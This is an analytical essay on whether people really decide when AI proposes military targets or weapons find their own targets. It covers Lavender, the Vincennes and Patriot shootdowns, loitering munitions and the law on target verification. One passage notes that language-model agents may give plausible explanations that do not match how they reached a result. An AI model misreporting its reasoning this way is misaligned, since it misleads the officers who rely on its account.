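In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar accepts that Anthropic's limit may be ethically valuable, but thinks it suggests that having a person authorise an attack is the central safeguard. In her view, this gives decision-support systems undeserved legitimacy. The public distrusts weapons that attack by themselves because such weapons seem unable to take due care, and an approving officer reassures people even if the officer cannot take due care either.

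Villar separates software that displays information from software that generates target profiles, by which she means recommended targets ready for attack. Officers using the first type can still judge for themselves who or what is a lawful target, but she argues that the second type has already removed the context they would need. This distinction matters to the disagreement about Lavender because the Israeli military describes it as software that displays information, while the officers described software that generates targets.

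Her distinction is useful but too sharp. A force can show officers a recommended target together with the intercepted calls, the video and the evidence against it, and give them an hour to study it. Language-model agents also cast doubt on her claim that AI does not infer contextual information. Davidovic's concern is that these agents interpret context in place of the officer.

Even so, Amodei's own reason for the limit supports much of Villar's criticism. If a model is too unreliable to attack by itself, it is almost as dangerous when an officer approves its proposals without checking them, because nearly all of its mistakes will get through. A rule against full autonomy still has some value because it keeps a person involved, and the force could give that person more time, better evidence or more authority, though the rule doesn't require it to.

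Some American lawmakers want rules that apply earlier in the process. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive now covers only weapon systems, and the change could extend it to software that draws up target lists. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

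### Whether software is like a human analyst

Defenders of these systems can reply that commanders have always approved targets that other people proposed. A general does not watch the drone video or translate the intercepted calls. Analysts do that and choose what to pass on, which limits what the general can decide. If the general still counts as the decision-maker, it seems inconsistent to deny this when software does the analysts' work.

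The reply is right about the general. Davidovic's prosecutor lost control of her decision to a human police officer, and the person who approved the strike on Minab relied on a record that people had failed to correct. A commander who approves an analyst's list without reading it approves it only in name, just as if a program had written the list. Human advice may also be worse than a program's. If a program makes fewer mistakes than the analysts it replaces, that is a good reason to use it.

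The analogy fails on the question of whether any person decided on the target. An analyst who proposes a target has usually considered it, just as somebody usually has when a gun crew fires at coordinates. But when a program proposes a building and an officer approves it unread, possibly nobody has considered it. By the officers' account of Lavender, nobody had considered whether a particular man was a militant before the strike that killed him.

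Analysts are also slow, which limits how many targets a commander receives. If a staff finds 50 targets a year, the commander can discuss each one. Software that finds 100 a day removes that limit. Unless the force adds reviewers, each target then gets less attention, even though the commander's authority has not changed. Someone who defends a system by comparing it to analysts should therefore say how many targets it proposes and how many people review them.

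Analysts who work separately tend to make different mistakes, and one may notice another's, while a program repeats the same mistake in every similar case. Lowering the program's threshold by a few points can also add thousands of names overnight. The difference between analysts and a program is smaller when all the analysts depend on one outdated database, as happened with Minab.

Commanders can question an analyst about what they saw, what they doubted and what they left out. An AI agent can answer the same questions, perhaps faster and in more detail. But a language model can produce a plausible explanation that does not match how it reached its result, so its answer needs checking against a record of the searches it ran. People also give false accounts of their reasons, but a commander who has worked with an analyst for a year has some idea of when to press harder, and the analyst knows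 that a careless answer could end a career.

The comparison therefore works best where analysts between the software and the commander examine each proposal before passing it on. An investigator can test this by asking an analyst why one building is on the list and the one next to it is not. If the analyst can answer from the evidence, a person has judged the target and used the software as a source. But if the analyst can say only that the program ranked the building higher, the analyst has approved the program's choice without judging the target.

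## Cases in which a person launches a weapon that finds its own target

An officer who approves a target from a list acts after the software proposes it. When a weapon finds its own target, the person acts first, by firing it or switching it on, and the machine completes the attack seconds or hours later. How much the person decided depends on when a human last made a choice and what that choice covered.

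### Two mistakes in air defence

Air-defence crews have worked with machines for decades. They usually see an aircraft only as a track, a symbol that a computer generates from radar returns. The crew selects a track, and the missile chases the aircraft. Official inquiries into two disasters found that the crews had erred in opposite ways.

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at it, and all 290 people on board died. The ship's data tapes showed the airliner climbing through about 12,000 feet and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, found that the equipment had worked,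 and that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role in the incident.

The Navy found that the combat system measured the aircraft's altitude correctly, but the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. Kahn and colleagues go further than these findings when they describe the case as a crew rejecting a correct identification by the system. The crew started from a procedure that treated unknown aircraft from Iran as presumed enemies, and the display did not make the climb obvious. Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the inquiry, recommended changing the ship's screens so that a captain could pick out vital data more easily.

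The captain, Will Rogers, made the last human choice when he turned the firing key. According to the inquiry, he had known of the aircraft as a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds. He misidentified it, but he decided to attack that particular aircraft and could have spared it.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The jet also did not answer the battery's electronic identification request. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide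 whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

The crew's decision also covered a single track, and they could have held fire. But that decision depended almost entirely on whether the object was a missile, and the software had already made that classification, using criteria people had set long before. The crew had little evidence of their own, partly because their battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider view of the airspace.

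The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, it would have produced about 41 false alarms, more than four for every missile engaged. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

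On April 2, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down an American Navy jet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's autonomy policy, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the software had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. A commander ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. On this account, the last human decision was to change a setting, and the people who made it did not know that it would launch a missile.

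Trusting the data more might have saved the airliner, but the Tornado might have been saved if the crew had doubted its classification. A rule to defer to the machine, or to doubt it, would therefore have prevented only one of the two disasters. Both crews needed a quick way to check one alarming belief against a separate source.

### From one known radar to any radar

A pilot who fires an anti-radiation missile at a radar has normally detected that radar and knows roughly where it is. Scharre puts the flight time of the American HARM missile at about four and a half minutes. The missile cannot circle and wait, so firing it makes little sense without a known target. The pilot makes the last human choice at launch by choosing one radar, and the missile only has to steer towards it. The missile can still go astray, for instance if the crew switches the radar off. In April 1999 a NATO missile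 fired at a Yugoslav radar hit a house in Sofia, the capital of neighbouring Bulgaria. Nobody selected that house, and the error was more like a shell missing its target than a person choosing the wrong one.

With target lock, a drone pilot marks a vehicle on the video and software keeps the drone pointed at it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, this was until recently the only way either side in Ukraine used machine vision at scale in attacks. The pilot makes the last choice when marking the vehicle, or later if the link survives and the pilot can still break off the attack. That choice covers one vehicle, and software that only follows that vehicle is carrying out the pilot's decision.

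This changes if the vehicle disappears behind a barn. Engineers could program the drone to abandon the attack, dive at the vehicle's last known position, or search for it again. If the drone searches, its software has to determine whether the next truck it detects is the same one. The longer the search lasts, the more likely the drone is to come across a different truck.

Suppose the truck was moving at 40 kilometres an hour and could have turned in any direction. It may be anywhere in a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the time since the software last detected it. Suppose also that the district has an average of two similar trucks per square kilometre, located at random. The expected number of other trucks in the circle, N, is twice the circle's area in square kilometres, and the chance that the circle contains no others is e^(−N).

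| Time since last seen | Radius of the circle | Area | Other similar trucks expected | Chance that there are none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 111 m | 0.04 km² | 0.08 | 93% |
| 30 seconds | 333 m | 0.35 km² | 0.7 | 50% |
| 1 minute | 667 m | 1.4 km² | 2.8 | 6% |
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² | 70 | almost zero |

After ten seconds, the drone will probably find the truck the pilot marked. The search area grows with the square of the time, so after a minute it is 36 times as large and probably contains other trucks the drone could attack instead. If the marked truck is in a convoy, as trucks often are, the drone is likely to attack the wrong one even after ten seconds.

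A narrower target type can offset a longer search. If the software could reliably recognise a rare model, with only one per ten square kilometres, there would be an 87% chance that no other was in the circle after a minute. But a precise description is of little use if the camera cannot make out the model's distinguishing features.

The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts for radars, searches far more widely than the HARM. Scharre puts its endurance at more than two and a half hours, over 30 times the HARM's flight time. Its crew can launch it without knowing of any particular radar, or whether one is switched on. People make their last choice at launch, when they select a type of signal, an area and a period.

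A crew that launches a Harpy can still be deciding to attack one known radar, if the crew has good reason to believe that no other radar will switch on within the Harpy's reach. If the crew sends it over a coast with a dozen unmapped radars, they have decided to attack some radar, but not which one.

### How wide a launch can be

Time, area and target type therefore have to be judged together. The Phalanx ship-defence gun can run for hours and, as Sari notes, needs no operator input during an engagement. But it protects only the space around a ship and reacts to incoming threats such as missiles, and few civilian objects behave like missiles. Its crew decides to destroy any such threat without deciding on each missile individually, which hardly matters because they would want to stop them all.

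Where such a weapon is used matters as much as how it is set. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, argues that autonomous weapons may work over the open ocean or at high altitude but cannot replace human judgement in close combat on the ground. On a street, a figure at a window could be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. He cites his own mistake in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He gave permission to fire, but the location was wrong and two Rangers were wounded.

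The story supports Ramos's warning about cluttered places better than it supports his confidence in people, since a trained officer at the scene, with several sources of information, still got it wrong. Ramos thinks software that flags contradictions might have changed the outcome. Using such software would still leave the decision to kill with a person, as he wants. A weapon launched to search a crowded street would face the same confusion, with nobody there to notice that something was wrong.

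In an April 2026 summary, the chair of the UN expert group called on states to keep autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter, prevent them from significantly changing their own mission parameters, and make sure people can deactivate them in time, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. Elliot Winter, the article's author, thinks the list is too weak on intervention and that the safest course is for an operator to keep direct control and be able to step in throughout.

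Winter's rule would exclude the Harpy and any drone that flies without a link. The chair's list is less restrictive, because a perimeter around a whole province counts as defined, just as one around a single radar station does. A force could make the list more precise by estimating, before each launch, how many objects within the weapon's reach would match its target description before the weapon stops searching. If a second match is likely, the launch is no longer a decision to attack a particular object.

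A missile launched at a fixed building will hit the same building whether it flies for five minutes or an hour, but a family may arrive during the flight. Longer flights weaken the decision to launch because the crew's knowledge of the surroundings goes out of date. If the weapon finds its own target, a longer flight can also change which object it attacks. Recalling the weapon helps with the outdated knowledge only if someone is watching the place.

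### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors and an explosive charge. It became famous in 2021, when a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported on fighting there in 2020. News reports soon described it as perhaps the first machine to have killed people by its own choice.

The panel established that the drone was in Libya, in breach of the embargo. It also wrote that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating forces and convoys loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It said users had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

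The panel did not identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 found its own target, or anyone killed in such an attack. Its sentence about the retreating troops also covers remotely piloted aircraft and other loitering munitions, so those weapons may have done all the killing. The claim about programming may describe what the drone could do without showing that its users had turned the function on. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the drone's image processing and machine learning, but its chief executive said in 2021 that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button, a claim he had an obvious interest in making.

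It is therefore unknown when a person last made a choice about the attack. If an operator watched the video and marked a truck, the drone belongs with weapons that stay locked on a target a person has selected. If somebody launched it towards the retreating column and let it find a vehicle, that person chose a type of target along a stretch of road, and the column may have contained dozens of vehicles of that type. Launch settings or radio records could show which happened, but the panel published neither.

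### The drone at Zaporizhzhia

The evidence from Ukraine is better but incomplete on the most important point. A Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the New York Times reported in August that AI had guided the drone, and an expert at CSIS called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system had killed civilians.

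The investigators' findings support different parts of that account:

- **Nobody steered it.** Meduza reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that the fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. This is good evidence that no pilot chose the target during the flight. It does not show that software chose it, because a cruise missile on a fixed course may need no operator either.
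- **It carried a capable computer.** Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in the drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. The module costs a few hundred dollars and has many uses in robotics, so finding one proves little about what it did. Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a Russian cruise missile in August.
- **Its software could recognise targets.** Experts read unencrypted data on a module. They said it held terrain images, which could keep a drone on course, and code showing which kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack. Only this finding directly supports the claim that the drone selected a target, and it comes from specialists on one side of the war.

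Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. It is reasonable to infer that this drone was of the same kind, particularly since Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack. On July 3, the Ukrainian news site DSnews.ua had already relayed a warning that Russian forces were using an autonomous version of the Molniya on a large scale at Zaporizhzhia. Meduza later described tests since May, so the extent of their use is also uncertain. Even complete code would show only what the drone could recognise. Investigators would need a recording of its last seconds to tell whether it had picked out a tank before it exploded.

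If the reports are right, the operators made the last human choice before launch, when they programmed the flight. The Insider says that they directed the drone to a specific gas station and left it to find a target there, such as a propane tank. They had therefore decided to attack that gas station, and they left the software very little to choose compared with a Harpy crew. The phrase "fully autonomous" in the headline of Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes the flight accurately but suggests a much wider choice of target than the operators seem to have given the drone.

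The software's choice of a tank may not explain the deaths. The drone hit a building on the way and never reached whatever it had selected, and a drone with fixed coordinates could have hit the same building. The lack of a link to a pilot mattered more, because a pilot watching the video might have seen people and turned the drone away.

Ukraine is testing similar systems in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, who said that the AI selects targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. To compare the operators' role with that in other cases, one would need to know whether they send each drone to a particular site or to a stretch of road where it may attack any military truck.

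### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

Britain is building a network, the Digital Targeting Web, that could affect both the approval of targets and the launch of weapons. It is meant to connect sensors, "deciders" and "effectors" such as missiles, artillery and armed drones. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published by the London defence institute RUSI on November 3, 2026, says the government has committed to a first usable version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. Britain has set aside more than a billion pounds for it.

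POST, the British parliament's research office for science and technology, describes the web as decision support for human operators. It adds that Britain has a policy of meaningful human control and does not currently use lethal autonomous weapons. In one of POST's imagined examples, people at a headquarters confirm that drones are approaching a base and order a jet to shoot them down. In another, a radar detects a suspected tank, a reconnaissance drone confirms its position and the system matches it to the best weapon nearby. POST does not say who approves the shot in the second example.

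The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which sets problems for companies to solve, calls for tools that identify targets automatically and present them to users. One of its principles is "Assume automation; prove trust", and it asks for designs that work at machine speed and keep permanent audit trails. It also requires humans to stay in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this leaves the decisions to the machines. The phrase was probably meant to describe the AI's role, since the same page has human operators checking the AI's output against the rules of engagement. But a company that followed the literal wording could still claim to meet the requirement with a human approval step that has no effect on the decision.

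In the workflow that the ministry describes, the last human choice would come when an operator validates a specific target proposed by the software. That validation would cover less if the web then assigned a weapon that searches for its own target, because the weapon would select from whatever matched when it arrived. Audit trails could record both steps, but designers would also have to set how long a validation remains valid. If the target were a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, a ten-minute limit would let the weapon search anywhere within almost seven kilometres of where the operator saw it, since the truck could have moved that far.

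## Who decides in the eyes of the law

Under the law of war, an operator who validates a target on a network such as Britain's has duties regardless of how much thought they gave the decision. The main duty is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of international armed conflicts. The duty falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Before attacking, they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, meaning something that forces may lawfully attack, and that no other rule in the Protocol forbids attacking it. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but Sari notes that the duty is also part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

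### The people who "plan or decide"

When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria said that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. According to Sari, most states now take a wider view. Under the British military manual, responsibility extends from commanders-in-chief and their planning staff to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. Responsibility depends on whether the person has any discretion in how to carry out the attack.

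By that criterion, the people who planned or decided on the launcher attack include the commander who authorised it, the staff who chose the images and kept the threshold of 70, the planner who assigned the drones, and the officer, who could refuse any vehicle. The company's engineers are harder to include. Their training pictures affected every strike, but they knew of no particular attack, so they can hardly be said to have planned one. The case for including them would be much stronger if they had worked at the headquarters and adjusted the program during the campaign.

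The program is not on the list. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) states that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. It says this in reply to some supporters of autonomous weapons, who describe the weapons as making a "decision". This settles who has the legal duties, but not whose choice determined the target. The crew that sent the munition into the valley decided on an attack in this legal sense, although none of them picked the eastern radar.

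An officer who has discretion also has the duty, even if they never use that discretion. A nominal approval is therefore still a decision in law, and it may be unlawful if the officer failed to check something they could feasibly have checked. But an officer has no real discretion if, for example, staff send every refused vehicle to a colleague who approves everything. Under the British criterion, the decision-maker would then be whoever set up that arrangement.

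### Four elements of verification

Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four elements:

1. **Information gathering:** finding out what the object is and what is happening around it.
2. **Reliability assessment:** judging how far to trust that information.
3. **Legal characterisation:** determining whether the object is a military objective that the attacker may lawfully attack.
4. **Individuation:** confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the other three steps concerned.

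Article 57 explicitly mentions only the third. Sari derives the others from the ordinary meaning of "verify", the drafting history and military practice. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, for instance, starts its list of feasible precautions with a review of whether the information about a target is accurate and reliable. Denmark's manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of each other. A picture and a score from the same program would not be independent, because the score was calculated from the picture.

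The duty applies to each person or object that armed forces attack, and Sari shows that courts have treated it this way. In the *Strugar* case, on the 1991 shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence to support treating the specific target as military and found none. In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court required "information which has been most thoroughly verified" before the army could treat a civilian as taking a direct part in hostilities.

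According to the officers' account of Lavender, commanders relied on a sample, which can show how accurate a list is on average but not whether a particular man on it is a militant. Checking that the target was male could not show this either. Under the American manual, which does not bind Israel, being a man of military age is not enough by itself to justify an attack. If the officers' account is accurate, the legality of each strike depended almost entirely on Lavender's rating.

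States disagree about how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari reports that Norway requires this to be more likely than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires an honest belief in good faith and rules out "mere speculation". Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. Sari thinks the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would do, so no fixed threshold is right.

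Whatever the standard, an attacker has to apply it to each target individually. Suppose 450 of the 500 flagged vehicles were launchers, so the list was 90% correct, but only 24 of the 60 vehicles with scores from 70 to 74 were launchers. Each vehicle in that group would have had a 40% chance of being a launcher. If the score were the only evidence, attacking any of them would have failed the Norwegian standard, even though the list as a whole would have passed easily.

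The duty also continues until the attack. The Danish and Norwegian manuals require staff to keep reassessing a target against current intelligence even after it is on an approved list. Neither manual binds the United States, but the school in Minab shows why the rule makes sense, since its database entry had been wrong for years when the missiles hit.

The duty to do "everything feasible" is a duty to make an effort, so an attacker can meet it and still be wrong. In judging what is feasible, an attacker may take account of military needs, including other demands on the same drones and the danger to troops who would have to gather more information. The law sets no minimum review time per target. But if the army in the launcher attack had enough spare officers to share the reviews, it would struggle to argue that it could not feasibly have spent more than 45 seconds on each vehicle.

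### How people and machines divide the elements

Sari uses two weapons to show how the division can shift. One is the radar-hunting Harpy. The other is a hypothetical weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise targets with a camera. A pilot using the SPICE-250 ordinarily chooses a type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb. In Sari's version, people send the weapon to search an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows. It ranks the vehicles it finds and divides its attack among them. The table compares both weapons with the launcher attack.

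| Element | Launcher attack | Harpy | Searching version of the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Staff choose the images and the program searches them | The munition detects radar signals in its area | The weapon searches its area with a camera |
| Reliability assessment | The program scores each vehicle and the officer looks at a picture | The munition compares each signal with a stored library | The weapon compares each object with features it has learned |
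| Legal characterisation | The commander approves the category and the officer is supposed to apply it to each vehicle | The operator approves the category before launch | The operator approves the categories before launch |
| Individuation | The drone's software finds the approved vehicle again | The munition confirms the radar and dives | The weapon confirms the vehicle and tracks it until impact |

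In Sari's two cases, people make the legal judgement in advance for a whole category of targets, and the machine applies it to a particular object. He considers the Harpy's share in the decision modest because it recognises a hostile radar by its signal, which also defines the category. The camera-guided weapon has a larger share because it relies on learned features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones. Its share would grow if it adjusted its own target profiles, because it would then be changing the category that people had approved.

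An officer's presence does not guarantee that people do more of the verification. If the officer in the launcher attack only confirmed the program's label, software did most of the verification for all four elements, much as in the searching weapon. Unlike with the searching weapon, however, the officer had an opportunity to do more.

### Verifying a target that nobody has found yet

People who launch a Harpy do not know which radar it will hit, so Sari argues that they cannot verify the target in full before launch. His argument against a purely human duty runs as follows:

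1. Verification concerns the specific object that the weapon will hit.
2. When a crew launches a weapon that finds its own target, there is not yet a specific object to verify.
3. The crew therefore cannot complete the duty at launch, and part of it remains for the weapon.
4. If only people could carry out that part, nobody could ever use such a weapon lawfully.
5. Neither the ICRC nor most states accept that conclusion, so they should give up the claim that legal assessments can never be delegated to a machine.

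Other duties depend on knowing the target. Attackers must not cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and they cannot estimate either without knowing what they will hit and what is around it. Under Article 57(3), attackers who can choose between targets offering a similar military advantage must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Sari thinks this rule may apply when a weapon chooses among several targets.

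The valley would be a clear example. If the three radars had similar military value, the crew should have preferred either of the two in open country to the one beside the village. The crew did not know there was a choice, and the munition selected among the radars by signal strength.

Sari describes three ways to meet the duties that remain after launch. The weapon can send its information back to people, which slows the attack. It can make the assessments itself, although nearly everyone agrees that AI cannot yet weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it less useful. The munition in the valley could do none of these things, because it had no radio link and its sensor, which detected only radar signals, could not recognise a village.

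The ICRC holds that people must determine before launch whether an attack is lawful, and that this determination "cannot be delegated to machine processes", though machines may carry out technical tasks. It treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, much as some rules on mines apply from the moment someone lays one. Users must therefore assess every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, allowing for any changes they could reasonably foresee.

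The ICRC accepts that this is possible only within strict limits. It would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, and only against objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars. A house is a lawful target only if the enemy is using it in a certain way, and that use can change while the weapon is in flight. People's status can change even faster, since a soldier who surrenders becomes protected at once. The ICRC therefore wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also wants them to ban those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, because using such weapons would be "tantamount to blind firing".

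Sari objects that the ICRC's line between technical and legal tasks is unclear. When a Harpy matches a signal to its library, it gathers information and tests whether that information is reliable, and both are parts of verification. He also points out that Article 57 does not expressly reserve any of this work for people. A machine can comply with the rule on doubtful targets by holding fire whenever its confidence is too low.

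His objection is sound, but his dilemma has exceptions. If scouts had found all three radars and checked each one and its surroundings just before launch, the crew would have verified the target whichever radar the munition hit. The same applies to a small area of sea where every ship is known to be an enemy warship. The ICRC's method works if people know everything the weapon could strike and little will change before it strikes. But people often send a weapon to search because they don't know what is there. The method then fails, and on the ICRC's view they should not launch.

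The two positions reach the same conclusion about the valley for different reasons. In the ICRC's view, the crew was at fault because it had not assessed every possible strike. In Sari's view, duties remained after launch that neither the crew nor the munition could carry out.

The ICRC and Sari could disagree about an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it. The ICRC's paper leaves out decision-support systems, but its premise that people must determine the lawfulness of the attacks they decide on would apply to this officer, who has not done so. Sari would look at how well the software had verified the targets. He accepts that a machine may carry out all four elements if it is reliable enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians, but he also holds that, other things being equal, people must do the work wherever they can feasibly do it with greater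 confidence than the machine. An army that defended unread approvals on this basis would need evidence that a proper review would have added little or taken too long.

### The American position on human judgement

American officials agree with the ICRC that legal duties fall on people. According to the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, the rules on distinguishing civilians from military targets and on excessive harm impose obligations on persons, not on weapons. The two sides disagree about whether the law also specifies how people must be involved.

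According to Mako and Al-Thani, writing for the Lieber Institute, American delegates in Geneva repeatedly argue that existing law already demands human judgement where it matters, and that fixed standards of control would put the United States at a disadvantage against enemies that ignored them. The delegates also argue that people remain accountable throughout, because commanders set the limits of a mission, operators monitor it and lawyers review each weapon before forces use it.

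If existing law requires human judgement, as some argue, a procedure in which nobody exercises it may be illegal even without a new treaty. Supporters of this argument rarely mention that consequence. Accountability is a weaker basis for the same conclusion, because an officer can be accountable for a strike without having exercised judgement about it.

In March 2026, the US delegation proposed the wording "good faith human judgement and care", which could be strict or lenient. An officer who honestly trusts the software acts in good faith, even if that trust is misplaced. The protection for civilians therefore depends on what "care" means. If it means following the procedure, 20 seconds per target might be enough wherever the procedure allows it. If it means doing everything feasible, the wording adds nothing to Article 57, which already requires that.

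### The Geneva talks and their extension to 2028

The UN Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) has not settled whether a person must make the legal assessment. Its June 2026 draft called for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human", and its December 2025 text used similar words. Sari thinks the June wording could mean either that a person must carry out the assessment or that a machine may do part of the work as long as a person answers for it.

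A United Nations transcript shows that before the group adopted its final report in September, Türkiye stated its understanding that references to control and human judgement set no legal standards beyond existing law and did not require constant direct human control. A state that takes this view could accept the report without changing how its officers approve attacks.

The Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva from November 16, was to decide the next step. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. Seven countries had wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. On October 29, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

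The convention's states decide by consensus, so a large majority was not enough. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban on weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order to fire, but the United States and others opposed a specific mandate for it. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Russia and Israel among the opponents. The conference ended early on November 21 with an agreement to keep working towards an instrument. The states left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

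Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the outcome disappointing, according to Ziegler. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

For now, anyone judging a strike has to rely on existing law. Even a binding instrument might not cover an officer who approves targets from a list, if it kept the expert group's exclusion of attacks in which people "determine" the specific target.

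### When a score counts as the decision

Civilian regulators and judges have done more to work out when a person's approval counts. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then the person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result.

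Under guidelines that Europe's data-protection authorities revised in 2018, a company can't escape the rule just by having an employee click "approve". Human oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the authorities still treat the decision as solely automated.

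The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but would not say how it weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

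The court rejected that argument and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also wanted to avoid a gap in legal protection. If the score were only preparation, Article 22 would not apply to the agency, and the only decision-maker would be the lender, which usually could not explain the score because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

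Britain wrote a similar idea into its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Because the Act also relaxed the restrictions on many automated decisions, the definition often determines which safeguards people get rather than whether a company may automate.

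### What the criterion would imply for a target score

None of these rules governs military operations. The EU regulation does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, and British law has exemptions for national security and defence. The SCHUFA judgment is useful here only because the judges had to answer the similar question of who decides when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it.

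Lavender is the closest military parallel because it rates people. If the intelligence officers' account is right, they drew on its rating at least as strongly as a bank draws on a credit score, so under the legal criterion the rating was the decision. If analysts examined each man independently, as the Israeli military says they must, the rating was only one source among others. The answer depends on how strongly the officers drew on the rating, which the criterion itself cannot settle.

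The 98% approval rate in the launcher attack resembles the German court's finding about low scores and refusals, but a careful officer would also have approved most of the flagged vehicles. To find out whether officers rely on the score or would reach the same answer without it, examiners could show them the same picture with different scores. Suppose 20 officers see a blurred lorry scored 91 and 20 others see it scored 72. If 18 in the first group approve a strike and only six in the second, the score is strongly influencing the decision, because nothing else differs. If about the same number approve in each group, the officers are probably judging the picture, though they may still be relying on the program's having flagged it. To check for that, examiners could show a third group the lorry without a flag or score.

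Applying the regulators' guidelines would also mean assessing the reviewer. The officer in the launcher attack had the authority to refuse and may have been competent to recognise a launcher. The requirement to consider all the relevant data is the hardest to meet, because the officer never saw most of it.

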